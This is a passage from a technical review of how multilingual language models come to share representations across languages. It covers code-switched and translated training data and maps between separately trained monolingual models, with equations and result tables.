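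Two of the tests do require both languages. In the adapted version of XQuAD, the passage is in one language and the question and answer are in the other. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 30.4 to 27.5 percent without mixed pages, and was 31.7 percent with the parallel pages restored. In MLQA, only the question is in the other language, and the model can copy the answer from the passage. The MLQA score rose from 21.7 to 23.2 percent without the mixed pages. This difference fits the retrieval results, since a model can find an answer in the passage from a rough match with the question but needs the right word to answer in another language. But the 1.5-point rise on MLQA after removing useful data is probably noise, and the 2.9-point fall on XQuAD isn't much larger.

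*OpenSeal* (2026) found a similar contrast when it continued training an existing model on translations into Southeast Asian languages. Replacing the translations with unrelated text in the same languages lowered translation scores by 9 to 15 points but did not significantly change XNLI scores.

The retrieval test is better evidence that languages still share features after filtering, because a model can't do well on it unless its representations of the two languages match. The model scored 92.5 percent, compared with 0.03 percent for guessing, so it almost certainly represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways.

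### Translations and anchors that the filter leaves

The filter examines one page at a time, so it removes translations only if both versions are on the same page. Many websites put each language on its own page, and these pages all pass the filter as single-language text. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual web collection, searched ordinary cleaned web documents for translations of one another and gathered about 230 million documents covering 406 language pairs.

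Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated how common such translations are in a web crawl from 2017 to 2020. They found that 9.4 percent of distinct English sentences and 17.5 percent of distinct French sentences had a translation elsewhere in the crawl. The proportion would have been smaller in the training data for Shao and colleagues' models, because they used a sample of web text, which often includes one version of a page without the other. Many of the translations Thompson and colleagues counted also link French to languages other than English.

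More than half of the translated sentences exist in at least three languages, and the more languages a sentence appears in, the worse the translations tend to be. Thompson and colleagues infer that machines produced most of these translations, often from low-quality English articles written to attract advertising. The French and German versions of such an article both come from one English text, so they don't describe the world independently.

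Models may also be able to use translations that they never process together, but this is less certain. Balashov (2025), in *Translation in the Wild*, calls this "global" learning, as opposed to "local" learning from a sentence and its translation in the same stretch of text, and suggests that the two reinforce each other in training. This hypothesis might help explain why Dufter and Schütze's small Bible models matched the languages better when the training text contained both versions of each verse, in separate passages.

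Single foreign words also pass the filter. Its first stage classifies whole sentences, so "I left my Schlüssel at home" counts as English, and a long English article with one short French quotation falls below the threshold. In Briakou and colleagues' sample of bilingual passages, foreign names and references were twice as common as real code-switching, and shorter mentions would not have counted as bilingual. Removing code-switched pages therefore tests the effect of long stretches of mixed text much better than the effect of isolated words.

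The shared vocabulary is probably the most important remaining link between the languages. All four use the Latin alphabet, and the models use a single set of 32,000 tokens for them. "Paris", "hotel", most numerals and many word fragments have the same embedding in English and French, with or without the filter. In Kallini and colleagues' GPT-style models, XNLI transfer from English to German almost disappeared without such shared tokens. These tokens could therefore be the main reason that sentence retrieval stayed above 90 percent in Shao and colleagues' models.

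Applying the same filter to English and Korean, or giving each language its own token numbers, would show how much of the sentence match depends on these anchors. Translations on separate pages could also be removed in principle, since HPLT's methods for collecting them could be used to identify which version to delete.

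## Adding translations and code-switched text

No filter can remove every translation or mixed-language sentence from web text, so some researchers have instead added more of them to the training data and measured whether the model shares more features across languages.

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann trained four GPT-style models with 1.4 billion parameters, each on 200 billion tokens. The training text was 80 percent English and 20 percent Finnish, and translated pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of it, depending on the model. Finnish is unrelated to English and has very different grammar, though both use the Latin alphabet.

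The pairs came from web pages and film subtitles, and the researchers presented them in 60 formats, such as a request for a translation followed by the answer. To keep the subject matter similar, they took 5 percent of each of the four models' training text from this collection. The model without pairs presumably received its share as separate sentences, and it may have been trained on both halves of some pairs at different times. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of placing a sentence next to its translation.

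### Four English–Finnish models

One of their measures is projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). Let $x$ be the model's vector for an English sentence and $y$ its vector for the Finnish translation. The method looks for a direction $a_1$ in the English vectors and a direction $b_1$ in the Finnish ones such that $a_1 \cdot x$ and $b_1 \cdot y$ rise and fall together as closely as possible over 20,000 translated pairs. If $a_1 \cdot x$ is high for sentences about money, for example, $b_1 \cdot y$ should be high for their translations. The method then finds the next-best pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is a weighted average of the correlations $\rho_i$:

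$$\text{PWCCA} = \sum_i w_i\,\rho_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger for directions that account for more of the model's vectors.

All four models reached a peak of about 0.7 in the middle layers, regardless of how many pairs they had processed. An untrained model scored far lower, and so did the trained models when the researchers shuffled the sentences so they no longer matched. The shuffled comparison matters because each vector has 2,048 values, enough that some directions will correlate by chance.

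However, $a_i$ and $b_i$ can point in different directions, so PWCCA can't show whether the two languages use the same coordinates. Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English, and the copies' embeddings had similar structures but didn't coincide. Those models might also score well on PWCCA. Counting neurons is more informative, because a neuron is a fixed part of the model that both languages can use. For each of the 132,096 neurons, Leino and Tiedemann measured how well its activity on a sentence predicts the sentence's language, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They counted a neuron as language-neutral if it scored at most 0.55 for both languages. The language-specific neurons in the table scored at least 0.75.

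| Neurons | No pairs | 1% pairs | 2% pairs | 5% pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-neutral | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Specific to Finnish | 4,666 | 4,485 | 4,538 | 4,531 |
| Specific to English | 3,448 | 3,208 | 3,165 | 3,201 |

The number of language-neutral neurons hardly differs between the models. The model without pairs has slightly more language-specific neurons, but raising the share of pairs from 1 to 5 percent made no further difference, and there is only one model per setting. Leino and Tiedemann also doubt that this count is a good measure of alignment, because it rose in all four models during training. A language-neutral neuron may also respond to something other than meaning, such as commas.

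Cosine similarity was even less reliable. In the trained models, translations were closer together than random English–Finnish pairs, but the same was true in the untrained model, whose values are all random. Leino and Tiedemann suspect that shared tokens cause this. If an English sentence and its translation both contain "Merkel" and "2016", their averaged vectors include some of the same random numbers, so they end up closer than two unrelated sentences. To demonstrate learned alignment by cosine similarity, the gap between translations and unrelated sentences therefore has to be larger than in an untrained model.

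The pairs did seem to help early in training. Leino and Tiedemann computed the average difference between the Finnish and English vectors and added it to the model's activity while it continued an English story, which made it write in Finnish. Another language model rated how well the continuation fitted the story, from 1 to 4. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the drop in rating compared with continuing a Finnish version of the story was smallest for the model with 5 percent pairs and largest for the model without pairs. By the end, the drops were 0.57 points with 5 percent pairs and 0.58 without.

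These results are consistent with a model that can learn to match English and Finnish without added translation pairs, and does so a little sooner with them. But the web text may still have contained translations, as Leino and Tiedemann acknowledge. The two languages also shared a vocabulary, so names and numerals linked them in every model. The study covers only one pair of languages, and its measures mostly compare whole sentences, whereas the mixed-language pages that Shao and colleagues removed mattered mainly for matching single words.

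### When the translations come

How well a model translates depends heavily on when translations are added during training. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on up to 167 billion tokens, mostly English. They added 4.5 billion tokens of Chinese–English and Indonesian–English translations at different points. The table shows the models' BLEU scores when the prompt included five worked examples.

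| Translations in training | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spread out, halves separated | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| At the start | 25.4 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Spread out, halves together | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| At the end | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

The second and fourth rows use the same sentences, so their scores differ only because one places each sentence next to its translation. The scores in the third row are from the best point in training. After the translations ran out, the model lost all ability to translate.

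These scores do not measure shared features. When Qorib and colleagues trained a model only on translations from English into Indonesian, it scored 44.3 in that direction but 0.1 in reverse, worse than the model trained without any translations. The same pairs of words match in both directions, so a model that has learned the matches could still fail in reverse if it has only been trained to write Indonesian after English.

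Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, compared joined and separate translations on a larger scale. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English documents and their French translations, either joining each pair or sampling the documents independently. Average accuracy on tests of reasoning and understanding never differed by more than 1.64 points. At 120 billion tokens, the BLEU score was 19.3 with separate documents and 14.2 with joined ones. It reached 34.0 when the model learned from joined documents first and separate ones for the last 20 billion tokens, and 22.3 when the order was reversed. The learning rate restarted and then fell in both two-stage runs, which may explain part of their advantage over the first two runs but can't explain the difference between the two orders.

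Qorib and colleagues found that translations added early in training gave no benefit by the end, while Huang, Lu and colleagues found that early translations helped most. The results probably differ because of the text that came after the translations. Qorib and colleagues continued training on text that was only 0.19 percent Indonesian and 0.12 percent Chinese, so the model's later training included little of either language. In Huang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the second stage still contained both languages in full. Early links between languages may therefore last as long as the model keeps training on both.

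### Foreign words in familiar sentences

Rooryck, Cai and colleagues tested this for code-switching in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 98 million parameters on roughly 100 million words, split equally among English, Dutch and Chinese. They used a large language model to rewrite two thirds of the text. In one third, it replaced some words in each sentence with words from one of the other languages, as in "Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas", where "dorp" means "village". In another third, it translated about half of the sentences. Each document in the remaining third stayed in one language.

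They measured alignment by translation retrieval among 997 sentences, so guessing would be right about 0.1 percent of the time. Their method lowers the similarity scores of sentences that are close to nearly all the others, because these would otherwise produce many false matches. Each figure is an average over layers 6 to 11 and over eight models.

| Training text, in random order | English–Dutch | English–Chinese | Dutch–Chinese |
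|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 78.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Words and sentences switched | 88.8 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| Words switched only | 85.5 | 48.1 | 38.5 |
| Sentences switched only | 86.1 | 46.6 | 37.4 |
| Translations added after whole documents | 86.0 | 25.3 | 20.6 |
| Random foreign words inserted | 76.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Code-switching raised English–Chinese retrieval from 5.4 to 65.5 percent. It had much less effect on English and Dutch, which already matched well, probably because they share an alphabet and many words and have similar grammar.

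A foreign word has to fit the context to help, as "Schlüssel" does in "I left my Schlüssel at home". Random foreign words didn't help. Whole translated documents produced only about half as much English–Chinese alignment as switched words, possibly because they link the two vocabularies less directly. The model can predict much of a Chinese translation from the Chinese text just before it.

The effect also spread beyond the switched words. Rooryck and colleagues compared words that had appeared inside foreign sentences with similar words that never had. They ranked candidate translations by similarity and scored the position of the correct one from 0 to 1. This score rose by 0.064 for the switched words and by 0.045 for the others. A model that has matched "dorp" with "village" has some information about where the Dutch words for "church" and "street" belong, because these words appear around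 "dorp".

To test whether the alignment lasts, they trained other models in three stages, first on text with switched words, then on text with switched sentences, and finally on text without code-switching. The alignment persisted through the last stage, and English–Chinese retrieval ended at 61.4 percent. The text in that stage still contained all the languages, as in the two-stage experiment with French.

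The 5.4 percent figure without mixing understates the match. In those models, the right Chinese sentence typically ranked about 105th of 997, while guessing would put it around 499th. Rooryck and colleagues conclude that code-switching sharpens a rough match that already exists. Anchors could have helped create that rough match, since the models used one vocabulary and Chinese text contains some Latin names and numerals.

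The alignment raised the average score on the main set of tests only slightly, from 46.4 to 46.7 in the three-stage models. But almost all of these tests were within one language, so they don't measure transfer between languages.

### A poor dictionary

A study with very similar models found no such benefit for Chinese. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026) used the same collection of texts and GPT-2 architecture, but trained each model on only two languages. They replaced about 10 percent of the words using a dictionary extracted automatically from translated film subtitles, rather than asking a language model to rewrite sentences.

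The models differed in two ways. The rate of switching either stayed constant or fell over four phases, reaching zero in the last. Either any word could be switched, or only nouns, verbs and adjectives could. The table shows retrieval from English among 1,000 sentences, averaged over three models.

| Switching | English to Dutch | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| Constant, any word | 30.5 | 2.7 |
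| Falling to zero, any word | 20.2 | 2.7 |
| Constant, some word types | 21.5 | 2.8 |
| Falling to zero, some word types | 17.2 | 2.6 |

Rooryck and colleagues corrected for sentences that attract false matches and averaged over several layers, so only the direction of the effect, not these percentages, can be compared with their results. For English and Chinese, the direction is the opposite. For English and Dutch, part of the gain remained after a final quarter of training without switches, though less than when switching continued to the end. These models also had less mixing late in training, so the study can't show how much alignment they gained and then lost.

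Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn suggest that Chinese and English may be too different for this kind of mixing, but that their dictionary may also be part of the problem. It always gives the most frequent translation, whatever the sentence means, and they built the Chinese half by aligning single characters and then joining them into phrases. Rooryck and colleagues succeeded with the same two languages, so the dictionary seems the more likely cause.

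On a test of Chinese grammar where guessing scores 50 percent, the models' accuracy fell from 76.0 percent to about 55. In the other study, random foreign words in a third of the text lowered accuracy on the same test only to 72.5 percent. Ten percent badly chosen words therefore seems too little to cause the larger drop. Something else may have gone wrong with the Chinese text, such as the way the program split it up and put it back together. The similarity of English and Chinese words rose with switching, but for unrelated words as well as translations, so the rise wasn't a sign of better matching.

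### More text and larger models

Deliberate code-switching still helps when models are trained on much more English text than in these two studies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese. They then put Chinese words or sentences into some of the English documents. Adding 100 million Chinese tokens this way raised average accuracy on Chinese tests to 43.1 percent, about the same as adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text (43.0). But the ordinary text was much better for predicting Chinese Wikipedia articles, with a perplexity of 29.0 instead of 38.5.

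The researchers also tested transfer directly by training the models on English XNLI examples and testing them in Chinese. The model with 2 billion tokens of code-switched Chinese scored 70.8 percent, while the one with 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese scored 67.3 percent. Their English scores were nearly equal. In this experiment, the mixed text improved both alignment and the model's ability to apply in Chinese what it had learned in English.

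Replacing an English word with a Chinese one worked better than keeping the English word and adding the Chinese in brackets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to the Chinese when the same meaning is already there in English.

In *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024) took the already pretrained 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 and trained it further on a billion tokens each of text with switched words, text with switched sentences, and unmixed Korean and English text. It scored 54.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge in Korean, compared with 49.8 percent after training on unmixed text alone. The gain was larger in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, from 29.0 to 39.1 percent. The smaller model also gained much more on a second Korean test, but the two models gained about the same on a third.

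Yoo and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model the same questions in English and Korean to check whether its answers agreed. It answered 46.4 percent of them correctly in both languages after training on code-switched text, 44.3 percent after training on unmixed text and 41.6 percent before either kind of training. So the effect persists in a larger model but is modest on this measure.

### Why natural mixing adds less

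Restoring code-switched web pages recovered only a little of the translation ability that Shao and colleagues' models had lost, whereas synthetic code-switching multiplied English–Chinese retrieval scores by twelve. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Shao and colleagues' result is for translation, and natural code-switching could have improved alignment without raising BLEU scores.

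The amount of mixed text also differs. Code-switched pages made up less than 2 percent of the web text, while Rooryck and colleagues altered two-thirds of theirs. But 2 percent of the web text's 120 billion tokens is 2.4 billion, more than 15 times the entire training text of the small models. The web-trained models also had far more other evidence. With 60 billion tokens per language, they already matched most sentences without any mixed pages. Each switched word can therefore help a small model with little Chinese text much more.

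The kind of mixing is probably at least as important. Synthetic text puts a word exactly where its translation would stand, thousands of times and for all sorts of words. People rarely write this way, and instead quote a song, name a company or add a foreign term in brackets. Wang and colleagues examined mixed text in two large collections and found that the most common kind of Chinese in English documents was annotation, where both languages express the same meaning. In Chinese documents, much of the English consisted of names and terms such as "Microsoft". A Chinese sentence about Microsoft gives the model an anchor but doesn't show which English word matches a Chinese verb.

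Synthetic code-switching also adds outside knowledge, because the language model that rewrote the sentences had already learned which words match, and the subtitle dictionary came from translations. The researchers in effect supplied a bilingual dictionary as running text, like Wu and colleagues did with their BERT-style models. The resulting alignment therefore can't show that a model would discover the same match from the world that the texts describe.

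Yet Wang and colleagues found that natural mixing also has a large effect. When they replaced every document that mixed English and Chinese with an unmixed one, the share of sentences closer to their own translation than to any other fell from 66 to 43 percent, and accuracy on Chinese tests fell from 37.9 to 32.8 percent. For a control model, they replaced an equal number of unmixed documents, and neither measure fell.

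The two filters removed very different text, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Shao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues removed every Chinese document that contained any English, often just a name or a technical term. This was about half of the Chinese documents, and the filter of Shao and colleagues would have kept most of them. Wang and colleagues therefore removed anchors, translations and longer mixed passages together, from a language with a hundredth as much text. They probably changed the subject matter as well, because Chinese documents without a single English word are less likely to be about software or medicine. The control model doesn't address that change, because its replacement documents were added alongside the mixed ones.

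### What can cause sharing and what does

Experiments that add code-switching show that mixed text can align two languages, even across scripts and in a model with little data. To find out whether it does so in ordinary training, researchers have to remove the mixed text that is normally there. The results so far depend on the languages. For English with French, German or Spanish, and with plenty of text in each, removing mixed pages hardly affects how well sentences are matched across languages. For English with a small amount of Chinese, removing every document with mixed text does considerable harm, though it isn't clear which part of the removed text is responsible.

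Adding translations, by contrast, produced little extra sharing between English and Finnish. Translations can still align languages. In the small models of Rooryck and colleagues, appending them raised English–Chinese retrieval from 5.4 to 25.3 percent. The English–Finnish models had far more text and a common alphabet. Their languages already matched well without the added pairs, so translations could add little new information.

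For the same reason, removing one link can seem harmless while others remain, as with the anchors in Fake-English. None of these experiments removed all the direct links at once. A stricter experiment would train on English and Chinese with separate token IDs, filter out mixed and translated text, and then restore one link at a time. Another approach is to train a separate model for each language, so that no token, page or parameter connects them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* reports that a single rotation can still map one model's representations onto the other's.

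## Models trained separately on single languages

Training a separate model on each language provides the strictest test, because the models share no parameters, tokens or training passages. If their representations still match, the cause must be either something the two collections of text have in common or the way such models learn in general.

Separately trained models use different coordinates even if they have learned the same concepts, so zero-shot transfer between them would be close to chance. Researchers therefore fit a map from one model's space to the other's, then test it on words or sentences they didn't use to fit it.

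### A linear map between word vectors

The first such maps connected word vectors, which are much simpler than language models. A small network learns one vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours, so "river" has the same vector in every sentence. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained separate networks on 575 million tokens of English, 84 million of Spanish and 155 million of Czech. They deleted every word with a capital letter and replaced all numbers with one token, so the maps did not depend on names or individual numerals.

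They took the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language and had Google Translate translate them. Writing $x_i$ for a word's vector and $z_i$ for its translation's, they looked for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert Wx_i - z_i \rVert^2$$

To test $W$, they multiplied the vectors of the next 1,000 words by it and took the nearest vector in the other language as the translation. The table shows the percentage of correct translations for this method and two simpler ones. One picks the word with the most similar spelling, and the other compares counts of neighbouring words.

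| Direction | Spelling | Neighbour counts | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 13 | 19 | 33 |
| Spanish to English | 18 | 20 | 35 |
| English to Czech | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| Czech to English | 7 | 11 | 23 |

These figures are low partly because the test counts synonyms as mistakes. Each vocabulary contains over 100,000 words, so guessing would almost never succeed. With several billion words of news per language, the English–Spanish figure rose to 53 percent, and the right word was among the five nearest 75 percent of the time.

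Mikolov and colleagues explain this with the one-world hypothesis. Languages share concepts "grounded in the real world", such as that a cat is smaller than a dog, so their vectors end up in similar arrangements. The experiment doesn't test that explanation against the others, since English and Spanish news also cover many of the same events.

### The best rotation

If a rotation places English vectors on top of their Spanish counterparts, the two sets already had the same shape, because a rotation preserves every distance and angle. A general matrix can also stretch and shear the space, so it can make two arrangements look more alike than they are.

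Finding the best rotation is known as the Procrustes problem. Let the columns of $X$ be the English vectors and those of $Y$ the vectors of their translations. $W$ has to satisfy $W^\top W = I$, which allows rotations and reflections. Because such a matrix doesn't change the length of any vector, the squared error expands to

$$\lVert WX-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top YX^\top)$$

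where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. Only the last term depends on $W$, so the best $W$ is the one that makes this trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition factors $YX^\top$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i \ge 0$. Then

$$\mathrm{tr}(W^\top U\Sigma V^\top)=\sum_i z_{ii}\,\sigma_i, \qquad Z=V^\top W^\top U$$

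$Z$ is orthogonal too, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which gives

$$W = UV^\top$$

In two dimensions a rotation is a single angle $\theta$, and the same solution becomes

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\sum (x_1y_2 - x_2y_1)}{\sum (x_1y_1 + x_2y_2)}$$

Suppose the dictionary contains only "dog" and "bridge", with the invented vectors below.

| Word pair | English vector | After rotation | Spanish vector |
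|---|---|---|---|
| dog, perro | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.8) |
| bridge, puente | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.5) |
| river, río | (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.6, 0.7) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The numerator is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the denominator is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the angle is about 53 degrees, with a cosine of 0.6 and a sine of 0.8. "River" is not in the dictionary, so it does not affect this angle. Before the rotation, the Spanish word closest in direction to "river" is "perro", and afterwards it is "río". This correct match is evidence that the two arrangements are alike.

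### Finding the map without a dictionary

The dictionary still supplies some knowledge of which words match. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) learned the mapping without one. They trained a discriminator network to tell mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones, and adjusted $W$ to make the discriminator fail. This works only if the cloud of mapped English vectors has the same shape and the same dense and sparse regions as the Spanish cloud. They then collected pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours and used them as a dictionary to compute the Procrustes solution.

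The table shows the percentage of 1,500 English words for which the method picked a correct translation from 200,000 candidates. All the vectors come from Wikipedia text with the digits removed.

| English to | Spanish | French | German | Russian | Chinese | Esperanto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a 5,000-word dictionary | 81.4 | 81.1 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 29.3 |
| Without a dictionary | 81.7 | 82.3 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 28.2 |

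For Spanish, French and German, using the dictionary did not improve the matching. The shapes of the two clouds of word vectors were enough to match English words with their foreign counterparts, even though no network had processed both languages.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the same method on languages with more complex word forms, and it often failed completely. They compared it with a Procrustes map that used only identically spelled words as its dictionary. They also built a network for each language by connecting each word to its nearest neighbours, then compared the networks using a measure that is 0 when their eigenvalues are the same.

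| Pair | No dictionary | Identical words as dictionary | Difference between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

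The Greek row shows that the search can fail even where a good map exists. Identically spelled words were enough to find a map that translated 43 percent of the test words, and even without them, about one run in ten did as well as the Turkish run. Søgaard and colleagues also shortened the vectors from 300 values to 40. Accuracy without a dictionary rose to 24 percent for Greek, 15 for Finnish and 14 for Estonian, but fell for the other languages. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) likewise found that the neighbour networks of two languages become more alike in fewer dimensions. The broad arrangement of words may therefore be more similar across languages than the details are.

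However, they don't agree exactly. The neighbour networks for frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations were identical in only one of ten random samples.

Subject matter had a large effect. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences from each. English and Spanish matched well without a dictionary when both came from the same source, and hardly at all when they didn't. Conneau and colleagues found a similar effect within English. Their method aligned two sets of vectors perfectly when both came from the same text, but less well when one came from Wikipedia and the other from newspapers, especially for rare words. The grammar is the same in both sources, so differences in topic and style must be responsible.

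The training algorithm also matters. When Søgaard and colleagues used one algorithm for English and a different one for Spanish, accuracy without a dictionary fell from 82 percent to zero, even though both were trained on Wikipedia. Models trained on text about the same world may not arrange words similarly enough for this search to match them.

### Single-language BERT models

Word vectors ignore context, so it wasn't obvious that the result would extend to language models. After their experiments with joint training, Wu and colleagues trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, then looked for rotations between them.

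They first aligned single words. The token embeddings of two BERT models could be rotated onto each other slightly better than ordinary word vectors with the same vocabulary. For the deeper layers, they averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences in 500,000 sentences. These averages aligned less well than word vectors, but better in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

Next they tested whether rotated vectors from one model would work with task layers trained on another. They kept the lower layers of the English model fixed and trained new layers on top to recognise named entities or parse sentences. To analyse a Chinese sentence, they ran it through the lower layers of the Chinese model, rotated the vectors into the English space and passed them to the English task layers. The rotation came from word pairs in 10,000 translated sentences. This worked fairly well, best with the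 middle layers, but usually not as well as a jointly trained model. Parsing lost less performance than entity recognition, and it lost none between English and French. Grammatical information may therefore align more easily than information about particular people and places, which isn't what you would expect from the one-world explanation.

The third comparison used whole sentences. A rotation fitted on 10,000 translated sentence pairs also matched many sentences to their translations in a different collection, and here the lower layers worked best.

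Wu and colleagues also measured similarity without fitting any map, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let row $i$ of $X$ be one model's vector for sentence $i$, and let row $i$ of $Y$ be the other model's vector for its translation, after subtracting the average vector from each set. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

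In this formula, the matrix $XX^\top$ is a table of how similar each sentence is to every other sentence in the first model, and $YY^\top$ is the same table for the second. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if each pair of sentences is equally similar in both models, and rotating either space does not change it.

The next table shows the average over all layers. In the first row, both models were trained on English, and the second set of sentences consists of paraphrases. In the last column, an untrained model replaces the second model.

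| Languages | One joint model | Separate models | Second model untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–English | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| English–French | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| English–German | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| English–Russian | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| English–Chinese | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

By this measure, an English model and a French one were almost as similar as two English models that differed only in their random starting values. For English and Chinese, training one model on both languages raised the similarity by only 0.01. This fits the view that joint training mainly gives languages common coordinates, and that much of their common shape exists without it.

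But the untrained models score between 0.41 and 0.50, so training adds only about 0.1 to the similarity between separate models. An untrained network can produce vectors that depend on a sentence's length and punctuation, which translations tend to preserve. In layer 7, two trained English models scored lower (0.24) than a trained model and an untrained one (0.32), so CKA values are hard to interpret without a baseline.

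### New embeddings for an English model

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, tried an intermediate case. They trained a BERT model on English alone, then froze all its layers and replaced its token embeddings with new ones for a second language. They trained the new embeddings by having the model fill in masked tokens in that language's Wikipedia. They then restored the English embeddings, fine-tuned the layers on English task examples, and swapped in the second language's embeddings for the test.

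The models aren't fully separate, because the two languages use the same layers. But those layers were trained only on English, and no training stage mixed the languages. Each language had its own vocabulary, apart from BERT's special markers. The table shows XNLI accuracy averaged over 15 languages, including English.

| Model | XNLI |
|---|---|
| English layers, new token embeddings | 67.8 |
| The same, with new position embeddings | 69.1 |
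| The same, with noise added in fine-tuning | 70.0 |
| Joint training on two languages, separate vocabularies | 71.1 |
| English layers trained on top of aligned word vectors | 60.1 |

Layers trained only on English scored within 1.1 points of the jointly trained model. For Chinese, the best version reached 70.6 percent and the joint model 72.5. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that a single-language model learns some abstractions that generalise to other languages. Aligned word vectors alone are not enough for this, because a model trained on top of them did far worse (last row).

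New position embeddings improved the average, although separate positions had greatly reduced sharing in Dufter and Schütze's small models. The results probably differ because the frozen layers already fix the coordinates, so positions no longer have to link the languages and can adapt to a different word order. With this version, the second stage sometimes failed for Greek, Thai and Swahili, so Artetxe and colleagues ran it three times and kept the model that did best on XNLI's development set. Selecting models this way gave these three languages a little help from translated task data.

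Yamaguchi and colleagues later froze a GPT-2-style model in a similar way, but the grammatical rule they tested didn't carry over to new tokens. Their test required the model to choose the right verb form, whereas XNLI needs only a rough match of meaning. The frozen layers also have to come from a suitable model. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) tried the same procedure with XLM-R, which had learned about 100 languages, and the results were much worse than using the model unchanged. This is probably because XLM-R's embeddings for different scripts lie in different regions, while random new embeddings all start in the same one.

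### Thirty-six pairs of GPT-style models

The most extensive test so far is *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, in which Zhou, Salhan, Arnett and Korhonen compared autoregressive models from *Goldfish* (2024), a collection with a separate model for each of 350 languages. They chose nine languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese), which form 36 pairs. The main models share the same design and have 125 million parameters each. Each was trained on about a gigabyte of text, adjusted for how much text its language needs to express the same content.

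For translated sentences, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78. Shuffling one side, so that sentences were no longer paired with their translations, lowered it to 0.17. For single words in context, the figures were 0.38 before shuffling and 0.03 after. Other test collections gave similar results.

The shuffled control rules out similarity that comes from the design of the models, but not similarity that comes from sentence length or punctuation. Translations resemble each other in these as well as in meaning, and shuffling removes all three resemblances at once. In the BERT comparison, an untrained French model scored 0.46 on matched sentences for this kind of reason. An untrained Goldfish model would be a better baseline for the 0.78.

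The match grew with the amount of training text, which is better evidence that training produces it. Zhou and colleagues trained four versions of each model, on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text, and CKA rose at every step while the shuffled values stayed low. They also say that alignment grows with model size, but the evidence for this is weak because size changed together with the data. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes have 39 million parameters, and the others have 125 million.

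Across the 36 pairs, the best predictor of CKA was how much the languages differ in grammar (rank correlation −0.64). Geographic distance (−0.44) and family relationship (−0.37) were weaker predictors. Pairs whose models predicted text badly also matched less well (−0.43), as you would expect if better models converge. These predictors overlap heavily, and the 36 values aren't independent because each language appears in eight pairs, so the ranking of predictors is only a rough guide.

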